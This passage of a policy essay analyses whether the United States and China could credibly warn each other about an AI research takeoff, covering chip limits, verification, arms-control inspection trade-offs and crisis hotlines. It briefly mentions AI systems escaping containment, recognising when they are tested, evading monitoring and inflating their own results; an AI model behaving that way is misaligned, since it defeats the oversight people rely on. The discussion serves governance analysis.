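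China would find it hard to pool chips that sit in different cities and belong to different companies to train a single model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. Pooling works better for running many copies of a finished model, each on its own experiment. It would therefore help China most once it had an automated researcher, which it doesn't have in the hypothetical case. Moving work from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's would also take time. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

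New chips wouldn't arrive quickly enough to change this. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main shortage in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

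Chinese companies used to get extra computing power most quickly by renting Nvidia chips abroad, which the November restrictions are meant to stop. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, describes the change in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), drawing partly on reporting by The Information. Data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need licences to host advanced chips for Chinese users, and existing sites have 90 days to obtain them. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from foreign data centres and has dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia. A warning to Beijing in early December would leave Chinese companies about ten weeks to use what remained of this capacity.

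Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese restraint, but during a takeoff American officials would be reluctant to supply the chips China would need to race. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as central to the American debate over chip controls, so news of a takeoff would probably strengthen the case for tightening them.

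### Whether better methods could make up the difference

Chinese companies have done well with few chips. In October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that China's best models were about three to six months behind the best American ones, according to Parekh. China could not have stayed that close with so little computing power unless its companies had good methods.

But some of that success depended on American technology. Chinese companies trained on Nvidia chips and used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September, and the DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. Outsiders have no outputs from an unreleased system to train on, so China could not distill the American company's automated researcher unless someone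 gained access to it.

If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, they would take about 2.4 years to offset Colossus 2's fourteenfold advantage over Horinger. If they cut it to a sixth each year, they would take about a year and a half. Both periods are much longer than the few months in the hypothetical case. Both figures also assume that the American company makes no progress, whereas in a takeoff its methods would be improving faster than anyone else's.

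Learning the company's methods could help a Chinese laboratory catch up much sooner, because an idea that took the company a year to find might take only weeks to copy. Stealing the model itself would save even more time. But an automated researcher needs chips, both to run and to carry out experiments. With a fourteenth of the company's computing power, the laboratory could run about a fourteenth as many copies of the same model, so it would still improve the system more slowly than the company would.

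Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. That seems right, and it means the chip shortage can protect an American lead only temporarily. The shortage is still likely to be a real limit during the first months after a warning.

### Cutting safety work

Dropping safety tests is the only step China could take on the day it received a warning. That would save weeks, or perhaps a few months, too little to overcome the chip shortage. But a government afraid of losing everything might take the risk anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials in an AI race could come to accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

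In the Armstrong model, a laggard has no reason to be reckless if it knows it is too far behind for recklessness to let it win. That reasoning is less reliable for a real government. Chinese leaders wouldn't know exactly how far behind they were, and they might hope that the American company would stumble or that a theft would suddenly bring them level. The danger would be greatest after a successful theft, when China had a powerful system that its engineers had not built and did not understand.

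The American company might cut corners too if it couldn't tell how fast China was responding. The White House would need to give the company its best estimate of China's progress and require the company to move more slowly. Otherwise, the warning could increase the danger at home.

Washington could also share safety methods with China when it disclosed the takeoff. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. American companies could similarly explain how they detect deception or contain a system that tries to escape. If Chinese developers can use those methods without doing the research themselves, being careful will slow them down less. Some safety methods would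 also make a Chinese system more useful, so engineers would have to choose what to share.

### If the United States received the warning

The United States could respond to a warning with far more computing power and money than China could. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with plans by four American companies to spend $650 billion in a single year. American laboratories could switch chips from serving customers to research within days, without building anything.

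The companies might need help to work together, since they compete for customers and staff and would hesitate to share their best methods. The political response could be fierce, because Trump has already declared that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). A frightened president could press the companies to cooperate, and Congress would probably provide the money.

News of a Chinese breakthrough would also help American companies more than news of an American one would help Chinese companies. If a Chinese laboratory achieved a takeoff with relatively few chips, it must have found an unusually good method. American companies could try to work out the method and apply it with many times the computing power. Beijing would therefore have a stronger reason than Washington to keep a breakthrough secret, even if it wanted to avoid a race.

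The race models also predict a worse outcome in this case. An American government would probably believe it could catch up, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect states to cut safety in that situation. It would also be the capable, hostile laggard that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe worry about. A Chinese leader who wanted to warn Washington would have good reason to seek promises about the American response before describing the breakthrough in any detail.

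## Could the message be believed and checked?

If the United States told China about a takeoff, China could check mainly the parts of the message that would frighten it. Washington could show within days that a company had built an extraordinary system. It would find it much harder to show that the company controlled the system, that the United States would not use it against China, or that the company had slowed its work. This imbalance is dangerous because China has the most reason to attack if it believes the takeoff is real but doesn't believe the American assurances.

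### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice from the sender, can help when both sides want the listener to know the truth, as the frightened states do in Baliga and Sjöström's work. It fails when the sender would gain from having a lie believed.

Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance that an American takeoff is real, which is odds of 3 to 7. When a message arrives, they should multiply those odds by the ratio of how likely the message was if the takeoff is real to how likely it was if it isn't. If an honest American government and a bluffing one would be equally likely to make the same phone call, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30%. To reach 90%, the figure for a bare disclosure in the earlier example of an attack, they would need evidence that is 21 times as likely if the takeoff is real as if it isn't.

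The call itself would be some evidence of a takeoff, because announcing one gives China a reason to hack or race, and a government with nothing to announce would usually avoid that. If a government with a takeoff would call half the time and one without would call a tenth of the time, a call is five times as likely from the first, and China's estimate rises to 68%. In the same example, that estimate already makes an attack worthwhile if China doubts the promises that come with the news.

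Costly signals are meant to be harder to fake, but a sacrifice doesn't by itself show that a government is peaceful. Suppose avoiding an early attack is worth 10 to a peaceful United States and 50 to one that plans to dominate China later. Both would sacrifice 8 to avoid the attack, so China would learn nothing from that gesture, and only the aggressor would sacrifice 20. Patell and Guest see more promise in pledges, which harm a government only if it breaks them. They add that a pledge may not have to last forever, since China might expect to catch up or find some other protection.

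### The transparency-security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why states seldom agree to limit their weapons even though arming is expensive for both sides. One reason is that each side fears the other will cheat. Inspections could ease that fear, but they can also reveal other military secrets. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

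An agreement therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements. In a simplified form of Coe and Vaynman's model, which ignores the lower value of later gains, a state has no reason to cheat secretly if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

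where

- *λ* is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period
- *τ* is the chance that the other side detects cheating that has not yet succeeded
- *S* is what the cheat loses when the agreement collapses
- *G* is what it gains by succeeding
- *k* is the cost of cheating.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If secret work has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other side needs a 22% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the other side needs about a 63% chance of detecting it. A takeoff would make secret work succeed unusually fast, so China would have to watch an American company very closely before it could trust a promise to slow down.

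Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use the access to overthrow him. The partial inspections never reassured Washington, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself.

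*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that agreements on dual-use technology are difficult when outsiders can't easily tell military from civilian uses, and when the technology is so widespread in a country's economy and armed forces that showing one part exposes others. AI has both features. Inspecting it also carries a risk that counting missiles does not, because a Chinese inspector who understood how an American company had automated its research could explain the method to colleagues in Beijing.

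Coe and Vaynman do see some hope, because inspections are less risky in a country with a free press, at sites that belong to civilian companies and hold few other secrets. American AI companies partly fit that description, though some also work for the Pentagon.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

A message about a takeoff would probably make four claims. They differ greatly in how far China could check them.

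| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What the evidence would give away | Could China check it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeoff is under way | Answers to hard problems that China chooses; a report by outside evaluators | The system's strength and, with fuller access, the methods behind it | Partly: it could set problems at once, but no known Chinese evaluator has access to an American laboratory |
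| It is under control | Safety tests, monitoring records, shared evaluations | Gaps in the company's safeguards; outputs that rivals could train on | Barely: the two governments have only talked of comparing tests, and the tests can mislead |
| We will not use it against you | Public pledges, legal limits, unchanged military routines | Military plans and weaknesses | Satellites can watch forces, but nothing can verify future intentions |
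| We have slowed it | Logs of what the chips are doing, audits, inspections | Code, data and the location of important sites | No: detailed proposals exist, but the two countries have agreed no inspections |

#### A takeoff is under way

Washington could prove that the system is powerful without explaining how it works. Chinese scientists could choose problems that no released model can solve and whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematical statements with proofs that a computer can verify. If Washington returned the answers in a few days, and a month later returned answers to a harder set even faster, China would have good evidence of rapid progress.

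But this wouldn't show that AI was doing most of the company's research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

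METR's assessment in October 2026 was an early version of this. Anthropic could remove confidential details, but METR could say that Anthropic had removed them and whether the findings depended on them. METR published its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. The two governments could use a similar arrangement, in which evaluators see everything and report only conclusions. But China would have to trust the evaluators, and METR is an American organisation that depends on companies for access.

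Findings based on close access can also be disputed. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. A sceptical analyst in Beijing could make the same objection and conclude that the acceleration Washington reported came mainly from more chips.

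#### It is under control

The company might not know whether this was true, because leading systems can often tell when they are being tested. An honest envoy could say only that the company had looked for signs of trouble and found none, and describe how it had checked.

The message's details would be sensitive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants evaluators to measure how well models can evade monitoring, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Such results would help China judge the danger, but a hostile reader would also learn from them what each monitor misses.

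A shared evaluation might limit how much the American side has to reveal. Chinese experts could write a test, and American staff could run it at a secure site and share only the scores. Nuclear scientists have designed equipment on the same principle, which measures a warhead behind a barrier and shows inspectors only a red or green light. The Chinese experts would still need a way to confirm that the staff had tested the company's best system and not a weaker one. Neither government has announced such a test.

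#### We will not use it against you

Patell and Guest point out that nobody in government has ever held the kind of power a decisive advantage would bring. Officials' good faith today is therefore weak evidence of how they would use that power, and China might assume the worst even if it thinks well of them now.

China can see whether bombers leave their bases, but not whether the United States plans to track Chinese submarines with AI, and American commanders would never open their files to prove that no such plan existed. The measures of restraint discussed earlier are meant to work around this problem by changing what Washington would gain or lose, but most would take longer to arrange than the hypothetical case allows.

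#### We have slowed it

OpenAI's leaders publicly claimed on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They named no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A pause like that sets a company back considerably, but rivals learn little from the claim if they can't verify that the pause happened.

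OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and it is taken before the later stages of training. Companies would agree not to pass a certain score until they could monitor their systems better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

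Perplexity would be weak proof of a slowdown. Each company measures it on its own private code, so the scores can't be compared directly. A company can also make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and most of the difference comes from later training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a company could game the measure, since it could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

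*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes checking what a company's chips are used for. The company would log every job, with its owner, the type of chip, the time used, and the code and data. Staff and AI tools would then sort the jobs into two groups, research that makes AI more capable and everything else. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals for each group, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second. An outside auditor would verify them.

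They concede that a determined cheat could defeat the basic scheme, for example by renting chips elsewhere or relabeling research as something harmless. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. But the logs would show an auditor almost everything a spy could want, so the auditor could hardly come from China.

China couldn't replace the audit with satellites either. In Dean and Larsen's example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing power used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, and the company uses much of the freed computing power to serve customers, so the site would look much the same from above. Switching off a data centre would be much easier to see from space. The shutdown would be an expensive signal that revealed few secrets, but the company could continue its research on chips elsewhere.

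### What outsiders can infer

Outside estimates of the computing power used to train AI models can be far off, as Anthropic showed in December 2026. Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, according to Radar Digital. Sam McCandlish, another founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power the company needs to train its models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He acknowledged that publishing the figure would weaken Anthropic's competitive position somewhat.

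Even careful estimates had been too high. In the LessWrong forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips, but halved the guess after the announcement.

Outsiders can estimate a company's total spending on computing better than its breakdown. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers customers' requests, experiments and training, and a rival looking for a takeoff needs to know how much goes to each.

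A Chinese analyst who overestimated the size of a training run would look for sites that are too large. Huawei's campus at Horinger, with chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, could carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. A site with 10,000 H100s could do the same in less than ten months, and there are far more sites of that size to watch. A takeoff would require much more than one training run, but the company could spread the work over several ordinary-looking buildings.

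The LessWrong author backslashN called the figure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing power the most dangerous systems need, which may well be more than that. Both could be right if monitoring can catch the largest projects now but becomes less reliable each year as AI methods improve. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* listed the basic problems as open research questions, including how governments could monitor even the chips they know about.

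Outsiders can't check Anthropic's new figure for its computing power, just as they couldn't check their own estimates. If they believe the figure, it is because the company had little to gain by understating it while calling for rules that would cover more of its own models.

### The 2014 cyber briefing

The United States has tried to explain a secretive technology to China before. In early 2014, the Obama administration briefed Chinese military leaders on American doctrine for cyber operations, David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that April. American officials hoped China would give a similar briefing. It had not done so by the time of Sanger's report, and no later Chinese briefing has become public. In May, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

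In Lawfare's *Thoughts on USG Candor to China on Cyber*, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, defends candor with China even if China doesn't reply. He argues that if Washington says nothing, China will assume the worst, then build up its own forces or mistake a minor operation for a major one. An explanation could help China read American actions correctly, which also benefits the United States. Washington could also tell China about limits it would rather hide from other adversaries.

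But Goldsmith couldn't see why Chinese officials would believe any of it. He knew of no way to demonstrate limits on cyber operations except "allowing the adversary to live in one's networks". The briefing seems to have been both safe and unconvincing because it revealed little. Much of the doctrine was already public, and China received hardly anything it could test.

The parallel supports a modest message about a takeoff. Washington shouldn't make its plan depend on China revealing its own progress in return. It also shouldn't expect China to give much weight to an explanation of American intentions unless it comes with something China can see.

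### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish the methods, the exact dates of discovery or the names of the affected algorithms. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged a faster move to newer, "post-quantum" cryptography. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two companies' findings prompted that warning.

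The US government was therefore the first outsider known to have heard of the discovery. It also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). No public record shows that anyone warned China in advance. *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, mentions only the US government as having been told. As with Mythos, China seems to have learned of an American capability when the public did.

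The announcement shows how to make a claim believable while hiding its basis. Two competitors reported similar findings. Both moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expense that would be hard to justify for a bluff. Britain's confirmation added an expert opinion, at least for governments that trust Britain.

China has some reason for suspicion. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a widely used standard for generating random numbers, and the American standards agency withdrew it the next year. A Chinese official might wonder why the same agency was now urging everyone to change ciphers. But Chinese cryptographers can study the new standards themselves, so they can protect their own networks without trusting the NSA.

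A bank that hears its cryptography has been broken can install a replacement without knowing how anyone broke the old one. China would have no similar remedy if it heard only that American AI was improving very fast, and it might do something more drastic.

### The fear of a bluff

Officials in Beijing might suspect that there was no takeoff. Washington could be trying to deter China from blockading Taiwan, win concessions in trade talks, or tempt China into spending heavily to copy something that didn't exist. They would know that the Pentagon once fed Moscow false details about stealth aircraft. They might also recall Ronald Reagan's missile shield, which worried Soviet leaders for years though nobody ever built it.

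This suspicion is fairly easy to answer. A test with problems chosen by China would expose a bluff within days, and the company's later products would expose it within a year. Bluffing would also be a strange risk, because if China believed the claim, it might sabotage American data centres over a breakthrough that hadn't happened.

A more serious worry is that the takeoff is real but the reassurance is false. Washington might promise to slow down so that China would too, then carry on in secret. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to use an agreement this way, and Chinese hawks no doubt expect the same of the United States. Test problems don't help, because they show what the system can do, not what its owners plan. Only a verified slowdown would resolve this worry, and the means of verifying one aren't ready.

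Washington would have little to gain from lying if its first message only reported the takeoff, offered safety methods and proposed a meeting of experts, and asked China for nothing else. Requests for Chinese restraint could wait until both sides had some way to check each other's conduct. However, a message that asks for so little may puzzle its readers and lead them to look for a hidden purpose.

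The Americans could also be sincere and wrong, for instance if the system had inflated its own results. An envoy who gave the evidence both for and against a takeoff would sound less dramatic but would be more likely to get a hearing next time.

A Chinese warning to Washington would meet more disbelief. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a government that controls the press and conceals much of its affairs, because inspectors might see other things it wants to hide. No outside group has published an assessment of a Chinese laboratory like METR's of Anthropic. Chinese companies publish the weights of many models, which lets anyone test them, but a company in the middle of a takeoff would give away its lead by doing so. American officials could confirm the breakthrough by testing the system on problems of their own, but they would have to take on trust most of what Beijing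 said about its control and its intentions.

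## Would the call be answered, and on which line?

China would probably receive a message about a takeoff if the American president arranged the contact in a calm week. An unexpected call during an emergency would be much less likely to get through, but Washington would most need a quick answer if the AI system escaped. Since 1999 Beijing has ignored or refused several urgent American calls, usually when it was angry about something the United States had just done.

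### The Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. Washington proposed a direct link that December, and it opened on 30 August 1963, according to Miller in *Nuclear Hotlines*.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow began as a teletype link, not the red telephone people often picture. Each side typed in its own language, and the receiving side translated. Writing was slower than talking, but it gave leaders time to think and left a record of the exact words. The two governments later added satellite links, fax machines and, in 2008, email.

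The line's first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, in which Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides. They exchanged 20 messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. President Lyndon Johnson assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States was trying to restrain Israel. Kosygin replied that Israel was still fighting in Syria. On 10 June he warned of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

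The hotline worked perfectly in technical terms, but for a few hours it made the crisis worse. Kosygin compared Johnson's assurances with what Israeli troops were doing, and Chinese leaders would compare American assurances about a takeoff with whatever they could see of American conduct. The line's speed was also a problem. Miller cites research on the 1967 messages that found leaders overlooked a key meeting between diplomats because reports of it travelled more slowly than the hotline traffic. A leader who learned of a takeoff by hotline might similarly react before any expert had explained it.

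On 23 October 1973, during the next Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to complain about Israeli breaches of a ceasefire. The most dangerous message of the war came the next night, over an ordinary telephone instead. The Soviet ambassador read Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, a letter in which Brezhnev warned Richard Nixon that Moscow might act alone if the United States would not help to enforce the ceasefire. Nixon's advisers met without him and raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. They didn't tell Moscow about the alert but expected it to notice.

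Leaders with a working hotline may still choose another channel or signal with their armed forces instead. They may also use the line to threaten. Kissinger wrote that he and an aide drafted a hotline message in 1971, during the war between India and Pakistan, "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

### The lines to Beijing

The United States and China have had direct lines only since 1998. That January they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on encounters at sea, and in April they announced a secure telephone link between the two presidents. They agreed on a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in February 2008, after years of negotiation, and added video to it in 2015. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) also lists two understandings from 2014 on military activities, a cybercrime hotline from 2016 and a Crisis Communications Working Group from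 2020.

Elmgren and Koh report that setting up a call on the Defense Telephone Link takes 48 hours' notice. An "unanswered" call on this link may therefore mean that China turned down a request to schedule one.

The working group met again in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), a principal director from the Pentagon met a Chinese senior colonel, and they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. Both officials are fairly junior for a message of this importance. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) describes the meeting as the group's fourth, although it would have been the seventh if the group had met every year since it began in 2020.

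In mid-November the two militaries were still negotiating the crisis communication memorandum they had promised in September. Disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by the Russian magazine *Profil*.

### What happened when Americans called

Freeman and McFarland give the fullest account of the urgent contacts. Elmgren and Koh describe several of the same cases but sometimes differ from the first account on which line the Americans tried.

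| Year | Event | Who tried | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade, by accident according to Washington | President Clinton | Leaders' line | President Jiang Zemin did not take the call for several days |
| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | The US ambassador in Beijing | Disputed: call to the foreign ministry, or leaders' line | The ministry answered after 12 hours |
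| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | US Navy | Ship's radio | The Chinese crew acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Milley | Defense Telephone Link | General Li took the call |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and General Milley | Military contacts, exact line unclear | No contact |
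| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary | Defense Telephone Link | China refused |

The accounts disagree mainly about 2001. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered that year, as in 1999. Freeman and McFarland instead describe a call from Ambassador Joseph Prueher to China's foreign ministry. Their version is more convincing because it identifies the caller and gives the length of the delay. It also fits how the crisis ended, since Prueher spent the next eleven days negotiating the release of the plane's 24 crew members and delivered the letter of regret that settled the matter. The 2001 case is therefore fairly good evidence that an ambassador can get a result, though slowly, but weak evidence about the leaders' hotline.

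In 2022 China cancelled military contacts with the United States, including the maritime consultations, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It didn't formally suspend the Defense Telephone Link, but Elmgren and Koh think the cancellations made the link unusable in practice. In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry said it had refused a US call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

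The list probably makes China look less responsive than it is, since refused calls are more likely to make the news than routine ones. For example, Biden and Xi had talked by telephone a few days before Pelosi landed in Taiwan. But the pattern is hard to dismiss. The one urgent call that China clearly welcomed came when its leaders feared an imminent American attack.

### Why Beijing often doesn't answer

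Part of the explanation is organisational. Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese system in which orders flow down more easily than information flows up. An American officer may have the authority to discuss an incident as it unfolds, but a Chinese officer who did so could face accusations of foreign influence. Chinese officers therefore don't want to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days or longer.

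This also limits what Washington could gain by trying several lines at once. If three lines each had an independent 50% chance of reaching someone within a day, at least one would get through 87.5% of the time. But the lines aren't independent, because the same few leaders decide whether the general, the diplomat and the AI regulator may talk. If those leaders haven't made up their minds, all three will stay silent.

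China also refuses to talk as a way to show displeasure. It has repeatedly suspended military contacts during quarrels and negotiated their return afterwards. An American official would call this reckless, since the two militaries most need to talk during a quarrel, but Beijing seems to regard contact as something the other side earns by behaving well.

The deepest objection is that many Chinese officials and scholars think crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China, such as spy flights and naval patrols, by making those risks seem manageable. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving seatbelts to people who speed. China wants the patrols to stop, and setting up a hotline looks like accepting them. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring phone call would waste.

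China's weaker position adds to its reluctance. Hu Bo, of Peking University, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could risk being open because they were militarily balanced, whereas the United States and China are not. Wu Riqiang, of Tsinghua University, says that Beijing prioritizes building its ability to retaliate and keeping it secret over reassuring others.

If Washington announced a takeoff and carried on at full speed, Chinese leaders could see the announcement as a seatbelt for the fastest driver yet. They would find it much harder to dismiss a warning that way if it came with an offer to slow down. News of a takeoff would also widen the imbalance Hu describes, so Beijing might become more secretive just as Washington asked it to open up.

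The record is less discouraging about the first message. The Americans made most of the failed calls within hours or days of an event that had angered China. A warning about a takeoff need not follow such an event, and the president could choose the day to send it. Washington also wouldn't need an immediate reply. If Chinese leaders took four days to agree on a response, that would be a small part of a process that lasts months, provided someone had shown them the message on the first day.

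### Whether AI might be different

Chinese leaders have started to include AI accidents in their emergency planning, as the 2025 National Emergency Response Plan shows. According to Elmgren and Koh, Xi has warned about loss of control and has repeatedly called for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, he also said the United States and China should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels.

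In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Officials who follow the party's journals would already have come across the idea of a takeoff, so an American envoy would no longer have to explain it from scratch.

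Chinese scholars have asked for contact too. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the May summit, collects some of their views. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, wants the two countries to report incidents to each other and set up crisis communication and early warning. But she insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, warns that loss of control over AI could spread to nuclear, biological and financial security. The newsletter cautions that such views are not government policy.

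I give these signs moderate weight. They suggest that Chinese leaders would take a message about AI seriously, which is a real change. They are much weaker evidence that a duty officer in Beijing could answer one at three in the morning, because officials can fully follow a domestic emergency plan without calling a foreign government.

The seatbelt objection is also weaker for some AI accidents than for naval patrols. China objects to American ships near its coast, so agreeing to rules for meeting them can look like a concession. A runaway system on Chinese servers would be a problem for China itself, and information about it would be useful whatever Beijing thinks of American policy. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off". If the United States told China about a controlled takeoff, Beijing would naturally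 ask whether the Americans had done so.

### Would China warn Washington?

China has tried to warn the United States before. In October 1950, during the Korean War, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. The message reached Washington, where officials doubted both the messenger and the threat. Freeman and McFarland point out that nobody asked Beijing whether to take such warnings seriously, and they call the results calamitous. At the time, China had no embassy in Washington and no direct line, but the episode shows that China will send a warning when it wants to prevent an American action.

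A Chinese takeoff would give Beijing much less reason to speak. Zhou wanted to stop the Americans, whereas a message about a breakthrough could make them race. China also prizes secrecy about its military strength, and it gave no known reply to the American cyber briefing of 2014. I think Beijing would probably keep a controlled takeoff secret, at least until it had decided what it wanted in return for slowing down.

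A government would be more likely to report an escaped AI system than a breakthrough, though the report might come late. The start of the COVID-19 pandemic is a discouraging comparison. The head of China's disease control agency spoke by phone with his American counterpart in early January 2020, so the professional contact worked. But Chinese authorities restricted what laboratories could publish, and a team in Shanghai released the virus's genome on 11 January without official permission. Experts may be willing to share what they know before their government allows it.

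Recent Chinese work on cryptography offers slight evidence of openness. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China compiled 556 findings about proposals in a competition to develop new Chinese security standards, and that Chinese AI models helped with 63 of the findings. Shanghai AI Laboratory found weaknesses in three proposals with its own model and notified their designers. But China had published the proposals so that people would attack them, and nobody was using them yet, so reporting their flaws was much easier than telling a rival about a weapon or an accident would be.

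If Beijing decided to call, it would have to choose among American offices. The Treasury has led the AI talks, the State Department runs the embassies, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the administration's AI task force, the "SI Force". Freeman and McFarland suggest a nonpartisan coordinator attached to the National Security Council who would stay on when presidents change. That official would be a sensible person for China to call, because the most likely failure on the American side is that agencies pass a message around until it leaks.

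### Comparing the routes

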